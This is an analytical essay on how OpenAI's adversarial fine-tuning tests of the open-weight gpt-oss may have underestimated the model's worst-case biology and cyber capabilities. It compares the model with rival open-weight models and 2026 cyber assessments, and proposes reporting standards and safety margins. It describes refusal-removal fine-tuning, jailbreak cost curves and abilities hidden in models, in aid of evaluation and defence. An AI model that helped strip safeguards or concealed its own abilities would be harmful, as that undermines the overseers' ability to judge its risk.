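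Whether fine-tuned gpt-oss outperformed experts on the tacit-knowledge test depends on the baseline. It scored 75.7%, below the 80% expert baseline but above the 63% that the model card gives as the 80th-percentile score for individual experts. METR counted three tests on which o3 had exceeded the experts. METR probably used a lower baseline too, since o3 scores below 80% on this test.

An outsider who does not know the threshold score H cannot calculate the margin H − C, and so cannot tell how large an elicitation gap would affect the decision. Not knowing H matters little on ProtocolQA, because gpt-oss scored well below both the median expert and the experts' consensus, but on tacit knowledge, whether there is any margin depends on the value of H.

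OpenAI has a reasonable defence of its flexible approach. Its Preparedness Framework provides for judgement based on all the evidence, and a single benchmark score would be a crude way to decide whether a model helps people cause severe harm. Fair criteria are also difficult to choose. Another reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because it provided a safety signal that the other benchmarks did not. However, a company can use judgement and still publish the scores that would trigger concern. METR acknowledges that new benchmarks make fixed thresholds awkward and suggests sharing updated thresholds with the public or external reviewers before the evaluations that use them.

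### Actors outside the threat model

METR had also asked OpenAI to clarify what it assumed about the computing power, skills and data available to low-resource actors. METR counts this recommendation as implemented because the paper has a section on the threat model, but that section mainly describes a well-funded adversary. Wallace and colleagues do not specify a budget for a novice, and the model card leaves cost estimates for later.

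METR notes that its review did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI's assumed adversary. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. Someone with much less money could download that version and train it further, because the start-up would already have paid for most of the capability training.

This weakens one of OpenAI's best arguments, that few people could match its training resources, because adversaries can build on what others release. For a novice with a few hundred dollars, C* could rise sharply when a well-funded company publishes a better starting point. How likely this is depends on whether anyone has a commercial or scientific reason to do the retraining, which the review did not examine.

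### Peer review at ICLR

ICLR later accepted the paper as a poster for its 2026 conference after a separate peer review. Academic reviewers do not work to a developer's release schedule, so they can ask for experiments that would take longer than 14 business days. But readers cannot tell from the acceptance what the reviewers thought of the training sets or the scaffolds, or whether the evaluation came close to the model's maximum capability. The published biology scores did not change as a result of peer review.

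Problems with the ICLR 2026 review process are also a reason to give acceptance slightly less weight than usual. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports that someone exploited a flaw in the review platform midway through the discussion period and released the identities of authors and reviewers for a large subset of submissions. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. None of this is evidence that anyone interfered with the review of this paper.

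## Comparisons with other models and tests after release

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by how far the fine-tuned model fell short of the High threshold. It also argued that adversaries would gain little from gpt-oss, because they could already download models of similar ability. The elicitation gap affects this second argument differently, because the comparison depends on how thoroughly OpenAI tested the other models as well as its own.

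### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's absolute risk and its marginal risk can differ widely. A model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen would have a high absolute risk, but releasing it would add little risk if an equally capable model were already on the internet. The best model of its kind may also still be too weak to help anyone cause serious harm.

Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can't meaningfully intervene once the weights are out. The release decision then depends largely on whether withholding the weights would deny adversaries anything they couldn't get elsewhere. OpenAI still needed both claims, because a developer that considered only marginal risk could justify releasing a very dangerous model as long as a competitor had released a similar one first.

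Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend the same combination in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare new models with existing ones. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, jointly produced the framework.

OpenAI used the closed model o3 to support both of its claims. Since o3 was below High, a weaker model should be too. OpenAI also used the version of o3 without refusals to represent the most that an adversary could already get from a closed model.

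In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3. They tested no other open-weight models on the CTFs or the cyber ranges, so they did not directly measure what gpt-oss added to the open-weight models already available. Their conclusion that gpt-oss added little in this domain depends on its weak performance there, which is an argument about absolute risk.

### The rival open-weight models

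In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, usually by a small margin. It did about as well as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the long-form threat questions, the differences between its score and those of the other three models were within noise.

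The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss did significantly better than all three models it was compared with, even before fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss "does not significantly advance frontier capabilities" because another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most of the tests. But OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss was below High relied heavily on troubleshooting. So some of the best evidence that gpt-oss was below High comes from a benchmark that gives some of the weakest support to the claim that it didn't significantly advance the frontier.

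On SecureBio's four tests, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored on average about 3–5 points higher than R1-0528 with browsing. The tests covered work with particular pathogens, basic methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. The virology test had only 101 questions and the specialist test only 70, so four points correspond to about four questions on the first and three on the second. Averaging over several tests reduces the noise, but a lead of this size could still shrink considerably if the tests were repeated.

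SecureBio's comparison also left out two of the three rival models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, because they came out too late for its analysis. A lead over R1-0528 therefore does not establish a lead over the best open-weight model available in August 2025. Kimi K2, for example, had matched gpt-oss on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test.

SecureBio's virology test also complicates the claim that gpt-oss was well below expert level. Human experts average 22% on the original version of the test, while gpt-oss scored 42.2% after anti-refusal training. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the experts also answered questions with images and gpt-oss can only read text. Even so, whether a model falls short of experts can depend on the choice of troubleshooting test.

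Benchmark scores also leave out practical differences between models. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, and how often it hallucinates. If two models score the same but one is much smaller, more people can afford to modify the smaller one, so releasing it may add danger that benchmarks don't measure.

### How under-elicitation affects the two claims

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but tested the rival models without any malicious fine-tuning. It also did not give them all the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. To see what follows, let g and r be the measured scores of gpt-oss and a rival, and let e_g and e_r be their elicitation gaps. An adversary could get gpt-oss to g + e_g and the rival to r + e_r, so

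true difference = (g − r) + e_g − e_r

The absolute claim depends only on e_g, the amount by which OpenAI underestimated gpt-oss, and this error can only make the model look safer than it is. The marginal claim also depends on how much OpenAI underestimated the rival, and the two errors shift the measured lead in opposite directions. If OpenAI underestimated the rival by more than it underestimated gpt-oss, the measured lead is too large, and the release added less than the scores suggest.

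In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes a new model and compares it with a rival as released.

| Model | Measured score | Elicitation gap | Best score an adversary could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, fine-tuned | 44 | 3 | 47 |
| Rival, as released | 40 | 7 | 47 |

The new model appears to lead by four points, but testing missed three points of its capability and seven of the comparison model's. The true lead is 4 + 3 − 7 = 0, so an adversary could do equally well with either. Suppose the threshold score is 46. The developer would report that the new model is below the threshold and adds four points to what is available, when it is actually above the threshold and adds nothing. Incomplete testing would therefore lead the developer to understate the model's absolute risk and overstate its marginal risk.

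The rivals may plausibly have had larger gaps than gpt-oss. Fine-tuning and browsing together raised gpt-oss by 7.7 points on tacit knowledge, and some of the rivals might have gained as much. Training can also help other models more than it helped gpt-oss. Qwen3, for example, improved after training on successful solutions to security challenges, while gpt-oss did not. Wallace and colleagues expect most differences in the setup to favour gpt-oss, so they trust a result more when a rival scores higher.

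However, the two gaps may differ little on SecureBio's tests. The biology training did not visibly raise gpt-oss's scores there, and R1-0528 already had a browser. If R1-0528 would have responded to training as gpt-oss did, its lack of fine-tuning explains little of the 3–5 points.

The rival's gap could also be smaller than the new model's. Some scaffolds help only models that are already good at planning, and gpt-oss had extensive training in using tools. If a better scaffold and a larger dataset would raise the new model in the example by ten points instead of three, and the rival by seven, the new model's true lead would be 4 + 10 − 7 = 7 points. Testing the rivals less thoroughly therefore makes the marginal claim cautious only if stronger methods would not help gpt-oss much more than the rivals.

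### A series of small increases

Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to High or Critical without any single large jump. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 30 on some test, and a score of 45 would be dangerous. If four developers in turn each release a model that beats the previous best by four points, the scores will be 34, 38, 42 and 46. The fourth release crosses the threshold, although each developer could truthfully say its model added only four points.

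The problem arises because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and an elicitation gap makes it worse. If an adversary could raise each of these models' scores by five points, the third release would already be dangerous at 47, though its developer would have reported 42.

Tse and colleagues also expect small increases to compound, and they recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold. They would also set capability thresholds lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, since the developer loses control over who uses the model and how. A lower threshold allows for some elicitation gap, but how much lower it should be depends on the size of the gap, which nobody has measured.

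### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

By mid-2026, open-weight models were getting much further in simulated cyberattacks than gpt-oss had in OpenAI's tests. The clearest results come from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, where an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July. UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once. The most capable closed models had completed it six and seven times in ten attempts each.

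The institutes also used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working exploits. The table combines their results with the more precise scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, was the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity in June.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | ExploitBench score | Flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 |
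|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24.4% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32.2% | 0 |
| Leading US closed models | 28.5 | 76.2% | 20 |

The later steps of the attack involve longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed explains, so an average of 17 steps does not mean that Kimi K3 was just over halfway to completing it. The network had no defenders and a planted route. The single completed run therefore shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes attack a small, weakly protected network once it has access, but not how often it would succeed against a real company.

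In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short security tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it, on a cyber range called The Last Ones. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than short tasks.

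Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar, later estimate. It finds that the best open-weight model on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August.

### Released models and modified ones

AISI measured the lag using open-weight models as released, with no special effort to improve their performance, and acknowledges that it probably underestimated their maximum capability slightly. UK AISI and CAISI do not report testing a modified Kimi K3 either. They published their assessment before Moonshot released the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

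These tests therefore give little evidence of what an adversary could achieve with more training. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 because it lacked security skills or because it could not sustain a long plan. This matters for fine-tuning because security exercises might teach missing skills but help less with planning, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss.

Kimi K3 may have been especially likely to improve with capability training. It did much worse on ExploitBench than its general ability would suggest. One explanation, according to The Decoder, is that Moonshot trained it partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, whose safety filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks. If this unproven explanation is right, the model may have lacked suitable examples more than underlying ability. Capability training could then raise its score considerably, and testing the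 released version would give a poor estimate of how high it could score.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic made an altered version of GLM-5.3 and found that it could weaken the model's refusals while preserving most of its normal performance. This resembles the anti-refusal stage of OpenAI's study, but it does not show how much additional security training would have improved the model.

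Few developers have reported such training themselves. Casper and colleagues knew of only one case, gpt-oss, and found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models. Tse and colleagues argue that developers need to run worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning before release. They describe how Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it published the weights. This gives a developer time to respond to problems, but partners who use the model as supplied cannot find out how dangerous further training would make it.

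### What Z.ai gained from more training

GLM-5.3 offers some evidence about further training, although Z.ai was improving a product, not imitating an adversary. The company says it kept GLM-5.2's base model and expanded the later stages of training with more tasks, more varied environments and more computing power. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the company reports that the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. TMTPost's *实测GLM-5.3* reports the company's claim that all the improvements came from this additional training.

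GLM-5.3 also completed 105 tasks on another test of exploit development with a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. On a test of work in a computer terminal, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The terminal result matters because OpenAI attributed many of gpt-oss's failures to weak general skills with tools, and Z.ai appears to have improved security and general skills together.

These are Z.ai's own figures, but two outside results make a large improvement credible. The British and American institutes had also measured 24.4% for GLM-5.2, so Z.ai did not exaggerate the gain by reporting too low a starting score. Anthropic later found that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark, compared with 56 for its own Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 had produced none in the institutes' tests. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it competes with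 Z.ai and argues for stricter control of such models, but it has no obvious reason to make a rival look nearly as capable as its own model.

In June, the score of the released GLM-5.2 would have been a poor guide to what training could achieve. If a developer had set its threshold at 50% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 would have been more than 25 points below it, yet two months later Z.ai had passed 50% with the same base model. OpenAI's small gains from training on 264 challenges are therefore not representative of what a much broader training programme can add to every model.

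But the comparison with an adversary is imperfect. Z.ai may have spent far more than the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed, and it had the staff and training system that had produced the earlier model. It may also have started from an unpublished stage of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 may have had more room to improve than gpt-oss, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that a large training gap is possible in cybersecurity, but only weak evidence that gpt-oss had one.

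### Closer to the thresholds

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that existing frontier models were "solidly below" High for cybersecurity. That margin was wide enough for OpenAI to tolerate considerable uncertainty about gpt-oss. By September 2026, OpenAI had designated its first model at Critical, the level above High, in *Path to Astra*.

That model, GPT-6 Astra, was closed, but its performance shows how much closer models have come to the thresholds. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

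AISI warned readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so many attackers could afford a bigger budget. The test was also easier in some ways than a real attack, because no security team responded and a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

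If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed models, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps closed models made in 2026. But developers of open-weight models can no longer assume that the thresholds are far away. A developer whose model scores just below High would need much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2025.

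Open-weight models' lag behind closed models may also be shorter for an adversary than the published figure. Evaluators measure this lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight release matches without further training. If a few weeks of capability training would let the open-weight model match a newer closed one, the adversary is less far behind.

### What later results can say about gpt-oss

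None of these 2026 assessments retested gpt-oss with more training data or a stronger scaffold. They can show that open-weight models as a group have become more capable and that further training has greatly improved at least one of them, but not whether OpenAI underestimated gpt-oss, because the newer models started from different base abilities. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so its one completed run on The Last Ones provides almost no evidence about whether gpt-oss could have completed OpenAI's ranges with better elicitation.

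A direct test would have to use the original gpt-oss weights and the same benchmarks, and change only the training data or the scaffold. Anyone can download the weights, but OpenAI built several of the biology tests, so OpenAI or a partner with access to them could most easily repeat that part. If the new version scored ten points higher and noise could not explain the difference, the original elicitation gap would be at least ten points for an adversary able to use the same methods. A failure to raise the score would be harder to interpret, since another strategy might still work.

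If a scaffold developed in 2027 helped gpt-oss pass a threshold, OpenAI's August 2025 estimate would prove too low for the lifetime of the weights, but its researchers could not have found that strategy at the time. To show that they missed something available to them, a later test would have to use methods and data that existed in August 2025, such as a few thousand more security challenges.

The answer probably matters less in practice now. As stronger open-weight models appear, an adversary has less reason to choose gpt-oss, so its marginal risk falls even if better methods make it more capable. For someone planning a cyberattack in late 2026, GLM-5.3 would be the more obvious choice. A retest would still be a valuable check on the method, because developers deciding whether to release much more capable models need to know how much a test like OpenAI's can underestimate a model's capabilities.

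## How the results should be qualified

Neither OpenAI nor any other developer could have tried every strategy open to an adversary before releasing gpt-oss or a similar model. But a developer can report its tests in enough detail for readers to see which strategies the result covers. It can also run extra tests to make a large elicitation gap less likely, and allow for the remaining uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model.

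### What a report should state

A low score after malicious fine-tuning may mean the model has reached its limit, but poor training data or scaffolding, or too few attempts, could produce the same score. The table lists what a developer should report and the mistake readers can make if each item is missing. The last column draws on the paper by Wallace and colleagues and on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

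| What to state | Mistake readers can make without it | Published for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary and budget | Applying the result to a richer or more specialised group | Assumed skills and a seven-figure computing budget, but not OpenAI's own spending |
| Number, source and skill coverage of training tasks | Taking a lack of suitable data for a limit of the model | 264 security challenges, broken down by category; biology sources without sizes |
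| Scaffold and tools | Blaming the model for failures of the software around it | A general description of the browser, terminal and security tools |
| Attempts, and tokens per attempt | Taking a rare success for an impossibility | 16 attempts per security challenge, scored as success within 12; no token limit |
| Uncertainty | Taking noise for a gain, or missing a real gain | Confidence intervals, which in cybersecurity ignore the choice of challenges |
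| Decision threshold | Misjudging how large an elicitation gap would matter | One indicative threshold, for TroubleshootingBench, and several expert baselines |
| Strategies left untested | Assuming that the developer tried everything reasonable | A general list of limitations |

Developers should report both how much the adversary could spend and how much they spent on the test. Without the second figure, readers may assume that a test designed around an adversary with a seven-figure budget cost that much. Developers should also list computing, data and staff time separately, since extra computing can't make up for missing training tasks.

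A report should state how many versions the developer tried and how it picked the one it reports. If ten versions are equally capable and each score has a standard error of three points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Choosing the version on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another removes this error.

A list of untested strategies is most useful when it separates what the developer tried without success from what it never tried. For example, OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning for AI self-improvement. In an appendix, Wallace and colleagues write that the elicitation gap in this area is probably small, because gpt-oss's ordinary training already included many software and research tasks. This prediction is sensible, but readers should not mistake it for a test result.

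Most of the table covers only sizes, budgets and scores, which are of little use to someone planning an attack. Where a full description of the data would be dangerous, the developer can publish the totals and show the rest to outside reviewers. Wallace and colleagues published only a high-level description of their method to avoid helping adversaries, and judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the remaining risk.

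### Tests that would strengthen the claim

A developer should begin with held-out tasks, because every later comparison depends on them. Specialists write these tasks and keep them from the team that trains the model. The tasks help detect when a model has merely learned the style of a benchmark, and they can cover skills missing from the training set. The main drawback is the time specialists must spend. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists submitted more than 100 laboratory procedures, and OpenAI kept 52.

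OpenAI has three questions for each of those procedures but used only one of them to compare models with experts. With 52 questions and a score of about 26%, the choice of questions alone could produce a standard error of up to six points. Using all 156 could reduce it to about 3.5 points, though the reduction would be somewhat smaller if questions about the same procedure are closely related. Running the models on the other 104 questions would cost little, but OpenAI would also have to pay experts to answer them.

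The next step is a positive control, a test in which the right answer is known. One team hides an ability in a copy of the model, as in the password experiments, and another tries to recover it without knowing what it is. Suppose the copy scores 10% with the ability hidden and 50% with it available. If the second team raises the score to 42%, it has recovered 32 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 80%. This requires an extra training run to hide the ability and another to recover it.

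A failed control is a strong sign of a fault, such as a broken grader or badly chosen training settings. A successful control is weaker evidence that the fine-tuning method works, since recovering an ability is easier than teaching one. To test whether its method can also teach, a developer could take a model trained without some harmless subject and measure how much of the subject the method can add.

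To find out whether more data would help, the developer trains separate versions on a quarter, half and all of its training tasks. If training cost is proportional to the number of tasks, the two smaller runs add 75% to the cost of the full run. However, a small test may be too imprecise to show whether more data helped. With 100 test tasks and scores near 50%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of seven percentage points. Detecting a gain of four points would take about 1,250 test tasks, though fewer if both versions attempt the same ones.

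Those runs address the size of the training set but not its variety. The developer can test variety by leaving one category, such as web applications, out of training and then testing the model on it. If training on the other categories barely helps with the omitted one, the developer has reason to worry about skills missing from the whole set, such as finding zero-days. This takes one further training run for each category left out.

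For scaffolds, the developer can hire two or more teams that work independently. Each team costs several weeks of specialist salaries, but different teams are less likely to overlook the same approaches. Their results also give a rough estimate of how many solvable tasks remain unsolved. Suppose one team's scaffold solves 40 tasks and another's solves 36, with 30 in common, for a total of 46 different tasks. The first team solved 30 of the second team's 36 tasks, or 83%, so if their successes are independent, its 40 tasks are about 83% of everything solvable. That suggests about 48 tasks are solvable, two of which neither team solved.

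Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two samples. Here the estimate is probably too low, because a task that is easy for one team tends to be easy for the other. It also applies only to the kinds of scaffold that the two teams would think of building.

Rerunning failed tasks with a larger inference budget, meaning more attempts or more tokens per attempt, shows whether the model failed only because its budget was too small. Developers can save money by rerunning a random sample of the failures. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks 12 times each and fails 60 of them. Rerunning 20 of the failures 12 times each, with ten times the tokens per attempt, costs as much as 2,400 of the original attempts, which is twice the cost of the original test. If the model now solves three of the 20, it would probably solve about nine of the 60. Even if it solves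 none, up to about 14% of the failures could still be solvable at the larger budget, at 95% confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Finally, the developer should combine the best dataset, scaffold and inference budget in a single run, since some improvements may appear only in combination.

### Reporting risk against the cost of an attack

Computer security engineers often rate a system by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this idea to prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They plot the share of successful attacks against the amount of computation used, and call the result a risk-compute curve. They also report the computation needed to succeed on half of the test prompts. Attack methods can differ by orders of magnitude in the computation they use, so comparing success rates after an equal number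 of tries may miss large differences in effort.

The same kind of curve would suit malicious fine-tuning. If C(b) is the best score the evaluator found with budget b, the most useful figure for a release decision is the smallest b at which C(b) reaches the threshold H. Ehghaghi and colleagues record an attack's cost as infinite when it never reaches the chosen success rate. For a release decision, "more than the largest budget tested" would be safer, because a larger budget or a better strategy might succeed.

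Evaluations should report the costs of training and attempts separately, because an adversary pays for training once but for attempts at every target. Suppose a model needs 400 attempts at $1 each to break into a system, but only 50 after $20,000 of extra training. The training saves money only if the adversary attacks at least 58 systems.

A count of computing operations also leaves out labor and data. Casper and colleagues note that studies are hard to compare because researchers measure the resources needed to modify a model variously in tokens, training steps, computing power or effort. They add that nobody knows how much the difficulty of obtaining training data would hinder an adversary. For a test like OpenAI's, a curve that shows only computing power could therefore leave out the most important resource.

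### Setting a safety margin

Even after these tests, some elicitation gap will probably remain. A developer can allow for it by acting as if the score were higher than the one it measured. If Δ is the allowance, the developer releases the model only when

C + Δ < H

Choosing Δ is difficult. Ideally, developers would base it on how much outsiders had improved on earlier pre-release scores using the same weights, but few such retests exist. Until more do, a developer has to rely on its own figures, such as the gain from the last doubling of the training data and the number of further doublings an adversary could carry out. It should add a margin for noise and for strategies it did not test.

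On TroubleshootingBench, a biology benchmark, gpt-oss scored 10.7 points below the indicative threshold. If the choice of questions gives a standard error of six points, a cautious allowance of two standard errors is 12 points. That is more than the 10.7-point gap, even before adding an allowance for better data or scaffolds.

On ProtocolQA, gpt-oss scored 28.2%, and two standard errors come to about nine points because the test has 108 questions. If the threshold is the experts' consensus score of 54%, subtracting that error leaves about 17 points to cover the elicitation gap. If it is the median expert's 42%, only about five are left. Even five might be enough, since all of OpenAI's biology training added 2.6 points on this test. Readers can't tell which threshold applies because OpenAI has not published its full criteria, as METR complained.

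One objection is that Δ is arbitrary, and that an overly cautious developer could block any release by setting it above H, since even a model that scores zero would then fail. It is at least as likely that a company that wants to release a model will choose a small Δ after seeing the score. Fixing Δ before the tests prevents both abuses. The developer can also state in advance which results would justify reducing Δ, for example a flat data curve and no gain from two independent scaffolds. This gives the developer a reason to run those tests and gives critics specific criteria to dispute.

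The costs of the two possible mistakes offer a less arbitrary way to choose. Let B be the benefit lost by withholding a safe model, L the net loss from releasing a dangerous one, and q the probability that an adversary could push the model past the threshold. Releasing is better on average when

q < B / (B + L)

If a developer can withdraw a closed model after a few weeks, so that L is four times B, it can accept a 20% chance of being wrong. If it can never withdraw an open-weight model and L is 19 times B, it can accept only 5%. Now suppose the developer believes small gaps are more likely than large ones, so it models its uncertainty as an exponential distribution with a mean of five points. The allowance should then be about eight points for the closed model and 15 for the open-weight one. These numbers are invented, and nobody yet has enough data to choose the distribution with confidence,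 but the example shows why an irreversible release needs a wider margin.

Another advantage of waiting is that a developer that withholds weights can still publish them later. But in the meantime, researchers lose a model they could have studied and modified freely. If equally capable weights are already available, a release also adds less harm, which reduces L. A wide margin is easiest to defend for a model that would be the most capable of its kind.

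### What official and company texts require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most detailed requirements of the texts considered here. According to the European Commission, the code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The part on severe risks, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Measure 4.1 requires them to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for "under-elicitation of model evaluations" and for capability improvements after the assessment.

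An appendix on elicitation requires developers to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", and lists fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and extra computing power as ways to do so. At a minimum, developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the scenario. Measure 5.1 also requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given the developer's release plans. This standard is demanding for open-weight models because users can modify them freely.

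The chapter covers most of the disclosure list. Developers must tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities, what resources the evaluators had, how scores compare with human baselines and what safety margin they used. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a scaffold fault affects 10% of attempts, five samples have only a 41% chance of including an affected attempt, although the AI Office can ask for more. These reports go to a regulator, so outside readers still depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

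For most risks and methods, the chapter suggests at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse the evaluations. But it sets no minimum for training tasks or scaffolds, so a developer could spend that long and still train on a small, narrow dataset.

gpt-oss itself may have fallen outside these rules. They applied to new models from 2 August 2025, three days before its release, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. But the AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group only if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. OpenAI reports 2.1 million hours on H100 processors for gpt-oss-120b. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the H100's peak speed at a common training precision, that comes to 7.6 × 10²⁴. The threshold is not the only way into the group, but an open-weight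 model can clearly be capable enough to warrant worst-case testing and still fall below it.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft with less force. NIST, the standards agency that published it, describes its practices as voluntary and highlights a new appendix on model evaluation. The consultation closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the first draft as warning that sharing weights "can significantly limit options to monitor for misuse" and to respond to it. That is a reason for developers to use a wide safety margin, though the warning does not specify how wide.

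OpenAI's own standard relies more on judgement. The company repeats in the gpt-oss model card its position that developers should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", and it decides what counts as reasonable. METR points out that, under the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that applied to gpt-oss, the final decision also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework.

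A shared reporting standard would make results easier to compare across companies. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that the field had no standard procedures yet for testing modified models. They worry that developers will add superficial safeguards that do well on weak tests. They also point out that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, although other changes to a model's parameters can also weaken its safety. A report limited to fine-tuning should therefore list those other changes as untested.

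### Comparison models and retesting

The *Safety & Security Chapter* also allows a shortcut that resembles OpenAI's use of o3. A developer can skip some duties, including independent external evaluation, if a new model is similarly safe to or safer than a "safe reference model". The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must include a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty.

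gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, but the comparison would still be difficult to use under this rule. The developer must also know of no difference in safeguards that could materially increase the risk. OpenAI can monitor o3's users and withdraw their access, which it cannot do for gpt-oss. A closed model is therefore a poor reference for an open-weight one, even when it is more capable.

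A developer should put a date on its conclusion about an open-weight model, because adversaries' methods keep improving. Under the chapter, developers must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which their justification would no longer hold. For gpt-oss, these could include a much better scaffold, a large public set of realistic security tasks or a retrained version that someone else has published.

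Retesting is worthwhile even though nobody can recall the released weights. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, security teams and biosecurity agencies can strengthen their defences, and hosting sites can stop distributing it. The developer can also correct decisions that relied on the old result, such as OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard. Under the chapter, if a reference model loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another, or else must complete the full process for the newer model.

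Repeated tests on the same weights would also show how much too low earlier estimates were. Developers could then base Δ on past errors instead of guesswork.

### Rewriting the claim about gpt-oss

In the model card, OpenAI asks whether adversaries could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability. It answers that, even with robust fine-tuning on its own training system, the model "did not reach High capability". The question is about everything an adversary could do, while the answer is about what OpenAI's researchers did. A properly qualified version would read something like this:

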